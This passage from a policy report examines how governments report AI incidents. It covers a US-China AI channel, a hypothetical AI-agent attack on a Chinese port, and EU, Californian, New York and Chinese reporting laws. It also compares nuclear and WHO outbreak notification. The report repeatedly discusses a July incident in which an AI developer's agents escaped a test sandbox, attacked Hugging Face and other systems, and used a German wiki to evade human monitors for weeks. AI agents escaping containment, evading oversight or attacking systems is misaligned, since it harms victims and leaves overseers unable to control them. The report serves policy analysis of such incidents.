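The AI channel grew out of trade talks, which could make it vulnerable. If those talks broke down, the officials responsible for the channel would be the same ones involved in the dispute. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two countries are still arguing over AI chips and export controls. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A second channel would help if one stopped working, though China has often cut off military contacts before other contacts.

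### Agents in a port

If the cranes at a large Chinese port suddenly stopped, the staff would first suspect an ordinary fault, and they would be right to. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and the American air traffic system within a week, and people suspected AI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

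By five o'clock the port's engineers have found AI agents inside the control system. The agents send their commands from rented servers in a third country, and some of the text they left behind reads like an American model's output. A Chinese official now has to decide what to ask the Americans. Asking where the agents came from involves four separate questions.

| Question | What the port can see | Who might find out |
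|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model? | The style of the text, which is weak evidence | Developers, by searching their logs |
| Who is running the agents? | Stolen or newly made accounts | The model's provider or the hosting company |
| Where are they running? | Addresses of servers in a third country | The hosting company and local police |
| Did anyone order the attack? | Almost nothing | Whoever gave the agents their task |

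The style of the text is weak evidence of which model wrote it, because a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers may write like Claude. A criminal could be running an open-weight model from either country on their own machines, leaving its developer with no logs to search. In the July incident, OpenAI trained the model, ran the agents and set the task, but did not ask the agents to attack Hugging Face.

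As Bessent describes the channel, each government would warn the other about its own models. But the victim of an incident may know about it first, as Hugging Face did in July. If an American model caused an incident in China and China noticed first, China would have to make the first call, so the channel needs to carry questions as well as warnings.

A useful first message would give the time of the attack, the type of system, and whether lives were in danger. It would include technical traces like those OpenAI and Hugging Face compared in July, such as server addresses and account names, and a request that the Americans have their developers search for matches. If China has not decided who is responsible, the caller should also say so plainly. That may be the most valuable part of the message, because the Americans would then know they have time to look.

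The American who answers can truthfully say only that the message has arrived, who is checking, and when the next call will be. China will want to hear that the United States did not order the attack. A civilian official would not know about secret operations and could deny one only after asking the intelligence agencies. Those agencies might refuse to answer even if they had nothing to do with the attack, because if they denied every operation that wasn't theirs, a later refusal to answer would amount to an admission.

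The IAPS design is also hardest to apply here. Elmgren and Koh would keep questions of blame off the channel and have clearly hostile acts by states handled elsewhere. But at five in the morning nobody knows whether this is a hostile act, so the two sides would have to start on the AI channel and agree in advance that doing so conceded nothing.

Over the next few hours, American officials ask the frontier companies to search their logs. If a company finds a match, it can stop the agents at the source. A search that finds nothing proves little, because the agents may be running on an open model, or staff may have missed the signs, as OpenAI's staff did for weeks.

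If there were a match, the American government might hesitate to tell China, because doing so could expose the company to lawsuits, reveal what an unreleased model can do, or disclose an unfixed software flaw that Chinese hackers could use against others. China also has reasons to withhold information. A full account of the damage would show a rival how to stop a Chinese port, and if Washington asked which cranes were still working, it could sound like an attacker checking the results. Each side could limit what it reveals by sharing the traces needed for a search but not the design of the port's systems or the full logs.

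Officials would make a second call the next morning to correct the first. Corrections will probably be needed, since both companies' first accounts of the July attack contained mistakes. If officials mark the first message as provisional, the other side is less likely to treat a correction as proof that they lied.

A government that had ordered the attack could use the same channel to call it an accident, and no wording of the message could prevent that. But if the Americans say that a company will shut down its agents at nine o'clock, the port's engineers can check whether the commands stop then. If they did, it would show that the Americans had found the source and were willing to act, though it would not prove that nobody had ordered the attack. The defence link requires 48 hours' notice, so a call over it would come too late for this check.

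## Reporting duties in European, American and Chinese law

China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure about an hour to report an incident to Chinese authorities. A port operator would face this deadline if AI agents stopped its cranes. The measures do not oblige the Chinese government to tell any other country, but the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to may depend on reports like these.

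Reporting duties written for AI developers are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California passed its reporting law, SB 53, that September, and New York and Illinois followed. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

### What the laws require

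| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Set by each member state |
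| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | A general-purpose model with systemic risk causes a serious incident; the code has a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As for Article 73 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
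| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
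| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely modelled on California's rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Damage to a network or its data above set thresholds, such as a leak affecting over a million people or direct losses above 5 million yuan | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others | Sector regulators and police, or the cyberspace authorities | Reports go to officials; no general duty to publish | Fines under existing laws, heavier if concealment causes major harm |

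Article 73 covers AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which the Act calls high-risk. A provider must report once it has established that its system probably caused the harm. The first report may be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate and correct the problem, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), reports complaints from companies that the Act leaves many terms undefined or vague. In September 2025 the Commission issued draft guidance with definitions and examples, which Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) summarises.

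It is unclear how much effect Article 73 has yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (Council of the EU, 2026), an amending regulation that postpones the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Its explanatory recital does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so the reporting duty appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, and until they apply, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

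Article 55 matters more for frontier developers because it covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The exact reporting deadlines come from a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily, as OpenAI has. The code also has companies report in stages, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. A company first reports the dates, the harm, the model involved, the chain of events and its response, as far as it knows them. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and include any related pattern of near misses.

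Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, while older models have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three American state laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It sets a very high threshold, with catastrophic harm defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A company whose model weights were stolen would have to tell California only if somebody was hurt as a result, while the EU code would require it to tell the AI Office within five days.

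China's measures cover network failures, whatever the cause. A port would report an attack by AI agents just as it would a software fault that did equal damage. A Chinese laboratory whose model had deceived its staff without damaging a network would have nothing to report under them. The measures require the fastest reporting of the five sets of rules. Operators that had taken reasonable precautions and reported promptly may receive lighter punishment, or none.

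### Whether the July attack had to be reported

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The deadlines below run from that date.

| Rule | Was a report required? | Deadline | What officials have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No; it did not yet apply, and a hacking test is not a high-risk use | – | – |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Disputed | 25 July under the code | OpenAI informed the Commission, reportedly before its role became public |
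| California | Disputed; the state says no | 4 August | The attack "did not meet the threshold" |
| New York | No; the law was not in force | 23 July if it had been | – |
| China | No; there was no known damage to a network in China | – | – |

The European dispute is partly about which model was responsible. The duties in Article 55 begin once a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, which gives the AI Office a much stronger claim than if the research model had acted alone. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents.

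It is also debatable whether the attack caused the kind of harm the Act requires. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so the AI Office would probably have to show serious harm to property. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, but its public models and datasets were intact. The code's five-day deadline for serious breaches fits the attack much better, but the code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definition.

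Bastians and Herbosch report that OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". If that refers to OpenAI's role, the company must have told the Commission on 20 or 21 July, well within the code's deadline. However, the article is on a repost site of uncertain origin, and informing officials is not the same as filing a formal report.

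Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article, adds that the AI Office sent formal requests for information after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. A company can now be fined solely for answering such a request incompletely. The office has few people to check the answers; The Next Web counted 36 in the enforcement unit in August.

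California's position is clearer. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, so the only possible basis for a report was the clause on deception. That clause applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

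Arnold and Llerena considered each condition in July. They thought the agents might have been deceptive, but there was little public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR published that evidence in an August report, 16 days after Snow had given the state's answer.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking on a set task, not a real attack on another company. Their reading is closer to the wording of the law. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the July damage was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. A prosecutor could argue that the condition depends on the ability the agents displayed, but most improvements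 in capability would then meet it too.

A company also has to interpret these conditions before it knows all the facts. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to already have the information that reporting is supposed to produce.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits, and reports within 72 hours of certain events that increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack.

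California eventually pursued OpenAI under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued it under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major laboratory faced the same problem.

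### Reports nobody clearly owed

OpenAI sent the Commission a formal report about its agents' use of the German wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), but nobody has said which rule required it.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the case does not obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and agents' chatter on a largely dormant website is hard to describe as serious harm to property. Hennis thinks OpenAI may have reported anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and relying on a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

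The Commission told Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another recently discovered incident, known as RubyGems after a repository of shared software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. EU officials thus learned of three OpenAI incidents but have confirmed a formal report for only one.

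A law that depends on finding a victim can miss incidents like the one involving the wiki. The agents did little measurable damage to the site, but they were using it to evade human monitors. A regulator concerned about loss of control would probably want to know that, even if the site's owners never complained. OpenAI says it has since created its own framework for disclosing misalignment. That may fill part of the gap, but the company can change the framework whenever it likes.

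The reporting of near misses has a similar problem. Hennis notes that the Act does not mention them, while the EU code mentions them three times as something companies should consider when assessing risks. Under the code, OpenAI should perhaps have reconsidered its safety framework after the alert of 27 June, when staff saw agents messaging each other during the test, but it would not have had to tell the AI Office about the alert at that point. OpenAI would have reported the near miss only if a serious incident followed, as background in the final report.

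California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. An injury caused by an unreleased model counts as an incident, and the reporting form must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are normally due every three months, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary might have mentioned the agents' messages, but the company writes it and decides what to include. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have a reason to assess less carefully.

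### A common definition and the public databases

Officials in different countries could compare incidents more easily if they used the same terms. The OECD's definitions come closest to a shared standard. They distinguish an ordinary AI incident from a serious one, which involves death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, serious violations of rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That list closely resembles the EU's, and the European Commission says its guidance on Article 73 is meant to align with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework.

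The framework would help officials match reports from different countries, but the OECD lets governments decide who must report and when. The July attack was fairly clearly an AI incident under the OECD's broad definition, because it damaged another company's property. Its legal status in the EU is disputed, and California decided that it did not qualify. A shared form would not have changed California's decision. China is not an OECD member but could still use the form.

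Public databases do not apply these legal thresholds. The AI Incident Database lists the July attack as incident 1604, with 12 reports attached. It numbers entries in sequence, so it had probably recorded about 1,600 incidents by then. Researchers can use the entry to find early accounts of the attack, and the whole collection to see what kinds of failure have occurred.

The total number of entries is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail. One entry, number 1604, covers an attack by about 700 agents that also involved other online services. Bonta's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone, and most of those could appear in a database only if someone made them public. The total would also rise if editors split one campaign into several entries.

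Press coverage adds further bias. A mistake at a famous company gets more attention than the same mistake at an obscure one, and events in countries with few technology reporters are easier to miss. The databases also do not record how many tasks AI systems completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. If entries doubled in a year while the number of tasks given to agents tripled, the number of entries per task would have fallen by a third. This would mean a lower failure rate only if people reported the same share of incidents in both years, which would be very doubtful after the summer of 2026, when journalists started looking for such cases.

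Mandatory reports could correct some of this because they draw on companies' internal records, but only if companies file enough of them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't tell whether a year without reports means that there were no qualifying incidents or that companies ignored the law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, which will at least show how many reports it has received.

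### What companies object to

Reporting an incident takes time, often from the engineers trying to stop it. California requires little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The EU code requires much more, and companies must keep the records for at least five years. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice while the incident is under way and a full report afterwards. They would let companies report most of the less urgent events periodically, and keep the fastest deadlines for the few incidents that need an immediate response from the police or other authorities.

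A more serious objection is that reporting exposes companies to legal action, because it gives investigators facts they might otherwise struggle to find. The EU code states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The clause does not prevent a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer from using the facts in a report. Bonta's lawsuit will not reassure companies, since one of its most striking figures apparently came from OpenAI itself. But the suit also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so silence did not protect the company from being sued either.

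OpenAI complains that California has singled it out for a problem that all the major laboratories share. This is a reasonable argument for mandatory reporting. As Arnold and Llerena point out, when disclosure is voluntary, the companies that reveal most attract the most scrutiny. If every developer had to report the same kinds of event, an honest company would stand out less. Regulators could also publish some reports without names so that others could learn from the mistakes.

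Companies also worry that reporting would expose weaknesses. A good report on the July attack would have described a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's software and how the agents exploited it, information that would be valuable to criminals until engineers had fixed the flaw. California's exemption from public-records requests and the EU's confidentiality rules help, but they don't protect a regulator from hackers, and an office that collected reports from every frontier company would be an attractive target. Companies could reduce that risk by describing the harm in a first notice and withholding the method until the flaw was fixed.

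Wider reporting duties would bring in more reports that turn out not to matter, and the AI Office's small staff might miss an important one among them. This is a good reason to keep most near-miss reports short and infrequent, but a weaker one for leaving out cases like the wiki, where a company already knows that its agents have evaded monitoring for weeks.

### Who tells other countries

Within the EU, a national authority that receives a serious incident report under Article 73 of the AI Act must immediately notify the Commission. Sharing reports outside the EU is optional. Arnold and Llerena cite Article 78(5), which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which they have confidentiality agreements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, shows that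 the board of member states' representatives is also supposed to contribute to cooperation with foreign authorities, but this provision does not require it to warn them of incidents.

SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments, so a warning to Australia or France would normally have to go through the federal government, which has no duty under SB 53 to forward it. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, even though the federal government is best placed to act on a threat to national security. In China, local offices pass reports of major incidents to the national authorities, but the measures create no duty to inform anyone abroad.

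None of these five rules would have required OpenAI or a regulator to tell Australia that an agent had got into its Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told Australia anyway, though late, in an email to a general government inbox.

Australia could pass its own law requiring any company whose agents enter Australian systems without permission to report it to a named office within a few days. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. An Australian law would need no treaty and no help from the US government. Australia could enforce it against companies that do business there, but would have little power over a developer with no Australian customers. If dozens of countries passed similar laws, a company whose agents had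 spread across many networks would have to work out which country each server was in and then meet dozens of deadlines, all during an emergency.

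## How nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks are reported between states

Governments already warn one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. In both cases a national office reports to one international agency, which passes the warning on. If governments handled AI incidents the same way, a company whose agents had spread across many networks could make one report to its own government and go back to stopping the agents. Several proposals for AI borrow from these two systems, which governments built or rebuilt after harmful delays in reporting.

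### The silence after Chernobyl

At 1.23 in the morning on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff looked for a leak at their own plant but found none, and other places also reported raised radiation. Swedish experts then used the wind and the mix of radioactive substances to trace the source to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences.

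Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state responsible must notify the IAEA and any countries that may be affected "forthwith", though it can notify those countries through the IAEA. The convention does not set a deadline in hours.

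The duty falls on governments that have joined the Convention and covers accidents at facilities run by companies under their jurisdiction. Similar wording would suit AI. Under it, the United States would have had to warn Australia about OpenAI's agent even if it had been running on rented servers in a third country.

A state's first notice has to give only the nature, time and place of the nuclear accident. The state then sends whatever it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken, and updates this information "at appropriate intervals". The cause may be "assumed or established", so a government can send its best guess. Affected countries can ask for more, and the reporting state can mark what it sends as confidential. Each member also names a contact point staffed at all hours.

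The main weakness is that the state that had the accident decides whether it was serious enough to report. The Convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site, and it lets a state opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when joining. Reporting is voluntary for accidents outside the Convention's scope, such as those involving nuclear weapons.

A country may not admit to a radioactive release even after other countries detect it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied having an accident, and no country has accepted responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident arguably did not require a notice.

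### A shared scale of severity

Governments also needed a common way to describe how severe an accident was. In 1990, experts brought together by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Most of the examples here come from the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

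| Level | Name | Example or rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | The highest level for an event that did no harm |
| 2 | Incident | The lowest level that the IAEA routinely asks countries to share |
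| 1 | Anomaly | A weakened safeguard, with no harm |

Raters score each event for harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that keep radiation inside a plant, and safeguards that failed even though nothing escaped. The event's rating is the highest of the three scores. The scale's designers included failed safeguards because most events do no harm, and nearly all would score zero on a scale based on harm alone. They capped the score for these near misses at Level 3, which applies only where the failure of every safeguard could cause an accident at Level 5 or above. Raters can add a level for poor procedures or a poor safety culture.

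On a similar scale for AI, the July attack on Hugging Face would have rated near the bottom for damage. But the failed safeguards could have put it at the top of the range for near misses, because the test's isolation failed and staff carried on after several warnings.

The levels would be harder to set for AI. Engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor contains, so they know the most it could release. Nobody can calculate the worst that an AI model could do if every safeguard failed, so raters would have to rely on capability tests and judgement.

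INES does not itself oblige anyone to report. The IAEA asks countries to report events at Level 2 or above, and any that attract international interest, within 24 hours if possible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require plant operators to use the scale, but it has promised to send the IAEA ratings for such events. It reissued its directive, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), in January 2026. An administration that rejects international control of AI has therefore continued a voluntary arrangement for reporting nuclear incidents.

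An accident's rating can change, as it did after Fukushima. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and many of its instruments stopped working. On 18 March, Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accident a provisional rating of Level 5 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), and on 12 April it raised this to Level 7. The Japanese industry ministry's *INES Rating* (METI, 2011) explains that the regulator had by then estimated the release at 3.7 × 10¹⁷ becquerels, a unit of radioactivity. A second Japanese body had estimated 6.3 × 10¹⁷. Both estimates were well above the Level 7 threshold of several times 10¹⁶, but were only 7% and 12% of the release from Chernobyl.

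Dalton (2011), in *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, adds that the Level 5 ratings had treated three reactors separately, while the Level 7 rating covered them together. Much of the change came from better estimates and from counting three reactors as one event, although a rise of two levels suggests an accident a hundred times as severe.

After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA published advice on rating events that are still unfolding, in *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (2014). On the first day, experts knew that the reactors had lost cooling, which meant at least Level 3, but they did not know how much radiation had escaped, so the true rating could have been anywhere from 3 to 7. The IAEA suggests saying "at least Level 3" at that stage, and later "at least Level 5", until the evidence supports a single figure. When the rating changes,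 officials should explain whether the accident has got worse or they have simply learned more. They should avoid changing it with every new fact, because people may then conclude that nobody understands the situation.

OpenAI did not say how many agents there were in its post of 21 July. It could have stated a minimum and a date for the next update, which would have given readers some idea of the scale without claiming more than staff knew.

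The IAEA also advises against using an INES rating to choose emergency measures, because raters assess what has already happened, but responders have to act before the facts are known. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead matches three severity classes to responses, from closer monitoring and isolation, through network shutdowns and a coordinated international response, to switching off critical infrastructure such as power. This gives responders a plan, but officials who know that a high rating will lead to a network shutdown have a reason to rate the incident lower. Sending the warning first and settling the rating separately would be safer.

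When Gomez and colleagues tested their eight-step framework, they also found that its severity scale had no way to combine scores from different categories of harm. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok had made sexualised images of people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour. The case scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any. Gomez and colleagues note that EU financial rules deal with a related problem by making firms assess incidents with the same root cause together.

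### How the World Health Organization hears of an outbreak

The World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote its rules on outbreaks after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The revised rules, the *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)*, took effect in 2007 and bound 196 countries by the European Commission's count. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026) explains that the rules bind every WHO member that does not opt out. Members can therefore change them without waiting for each country to ratify a new treaty. The UN General Assembly has no comparable power to make binding rules on AI. The United States opted out of the latest amendments in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

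When news of an urgent event reaches national officials, they have 48 hours to assess it. Esther Hamblion of the WHO lists the four questions they must answer in *IHR Operational Processes* (Hamblion, 2023):

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

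If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Officials can answer them before they know what is making people ill. The rules cover chemical and radioactive causes as well as infections. Countries must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, and human influenza of a new subtype, whatever the answers.

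Gomez and colleagues copy this "always notify" list for AI. Their framework requires immediate escalation if a model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone has stolen a model's weights, or a developer has lost control of a model. A fixed list makes it harder for officials to argue that an embarrassing event was not serious. But "lost control" is less clear than "smallpox", which a laboratory test can confirm, so the list would need precise definitions.

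A reluctant government can delay notification by prolonging its assessment, because the 24-hour deadline starts only when officials finish assessing the event. India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States proposed adding the 48-hour limit on assessments to the article on notification, according to a WHO (2023) compilation of proposed amendments. The amendments adopted in 2024 did not make this change, so the limit remains in an annex about what national health systems should be able to do.

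Governments can also talk to the WHO before they are sure. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* allows officials to discuss a strongly suspected case while they wait for laboratory results. The 2024 amendments encourage this by stating that countries that lack the information to answer the four questions "should" keep the WHO informed, where the old text said "may" (European Commission, *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024).

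The WHO searches for outbreaks itself rather than relying on governments to report them. Hamblion writes that its staff and software scan about 60,000 pieces of information in an average month, including media reports. They find about 1,000 relevant signals and 35 new events, and carry out a full rapid risk assessment of about five. When an unreported event looks serious, the WHO asks the government concerned to verify it, and the government must reply within 24 hours with what it knows. In 2022, 66% of replies came in 24 to 48 hours, which means many missed the deadline. Countries must also tell the WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence of a risk abroad, for example when an infected traveller arrives.

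The WHO cannot force a government to answer truthfully, but if a country refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO should share the information it has with other countries. Otherwise it keeps early reports fairly private. It first posts information on a secure site for national health offices, and it publishes public notices about only some events.

The power to request verification may be the most useful part of the system for AI. After outsiders found agents on the German wiki, an international office could have sent the evidence to the American government, without first proving whose agents they were, and expected an answer from OpenAI within a day.

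### COVID-19 and the price of reporting

The WHO learned of COVID-19 unofficially on 31 December 2019, when its China office noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked China for information the next day. China replied a little late, on 3 January, and reported 44 patients.

China was much slower to share what it learned next. Several Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by early January, but other countries could not see it until a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The rules already required China to keep giving the WHO accurate and detailed information, but the WHO could neither send inspectors without China's consent nor impose a penalty.

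Local authorities also punished people who spoke up. On 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease, and he died of it five weeks later. National officials cannot report an outbreak if doctors are too frightened to tell them about it, and the same is true of AI incidents if employees of AI companies are too frightened to disclose them.

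The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee had failed to agree on whether there was one. It had no lower level of alarm to declare in the meantime. The 2024 amendments added a higher category, the "pandemic emergency", but nothing below an emergency. A scale like INES would have let the WHO raise the alarm in steps.

South Africa's experience in 2021 shows why a government might hesitate to report. On 24 November it told the WHO about a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron. Its scientists had found the variant quickly because the country was unusually good at genetic sequencing. Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa the next day, and the European Union and the United States followed. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its scientific skill. Dutch laboratories later found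 Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it was already in Europe when South Africa reported it.

The health regulations offered the reporting country little protection. A country that seriously restricts travel must inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its scientific reasons. The WHO can ask it to reconsider, but cannot lift a ban or compensate the country that reported. Other governments learned from this episode that reporting early could cost them a season's tourism revenue.

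Such losses encourage concealment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company or country loses 10 units if it reports an incident, and 60 if it hides the incident and is found out. It is then better off on average hiding the incident whenever the chance of discovery is below one in six. If other countries agree to respond more gently, so that it loses only 5 by reporting, it is better off hiding only when the chance of discovery is below one in twelve. Better detection by outsiders and better treatment of those who report therefore both discourage hiding, and less detection is needed when those who report lose little.

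*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes two ways to make reporting less risky for those who do it. Some systems accept anonymous or confidential reports, and American aviation offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who voluntarily report safety problems. For AI, governments could agree not to block a company's models solely because of a provisional notice, or at least to publish their reasons if they did. Any immunity should cover the act of reporting but not the harm itself, so that a careless company can't escape liability by filing a report.

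### How certain a first notice should be

Officials who wait until they are sure will warn others too late, but if they report every suspicion, people will soon stop reading their notices. For example, suppose a country's officials look at 1,000 suspicious AI events in a year, of which 10 are serious. Their first check catches 9 of the serious events but also wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 harmless ones.

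The check catches 9 of the 10 serious events, but it also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless ones (5%). Only about 15% of the alarms are therefore real. The check is quite good, but harmless events outnumber serious ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Officials can then run a second check of the same quality. The table compares two ways of using it, assuming the two checks' errors are independent.

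| Rule for raising the alarm | Serious events caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
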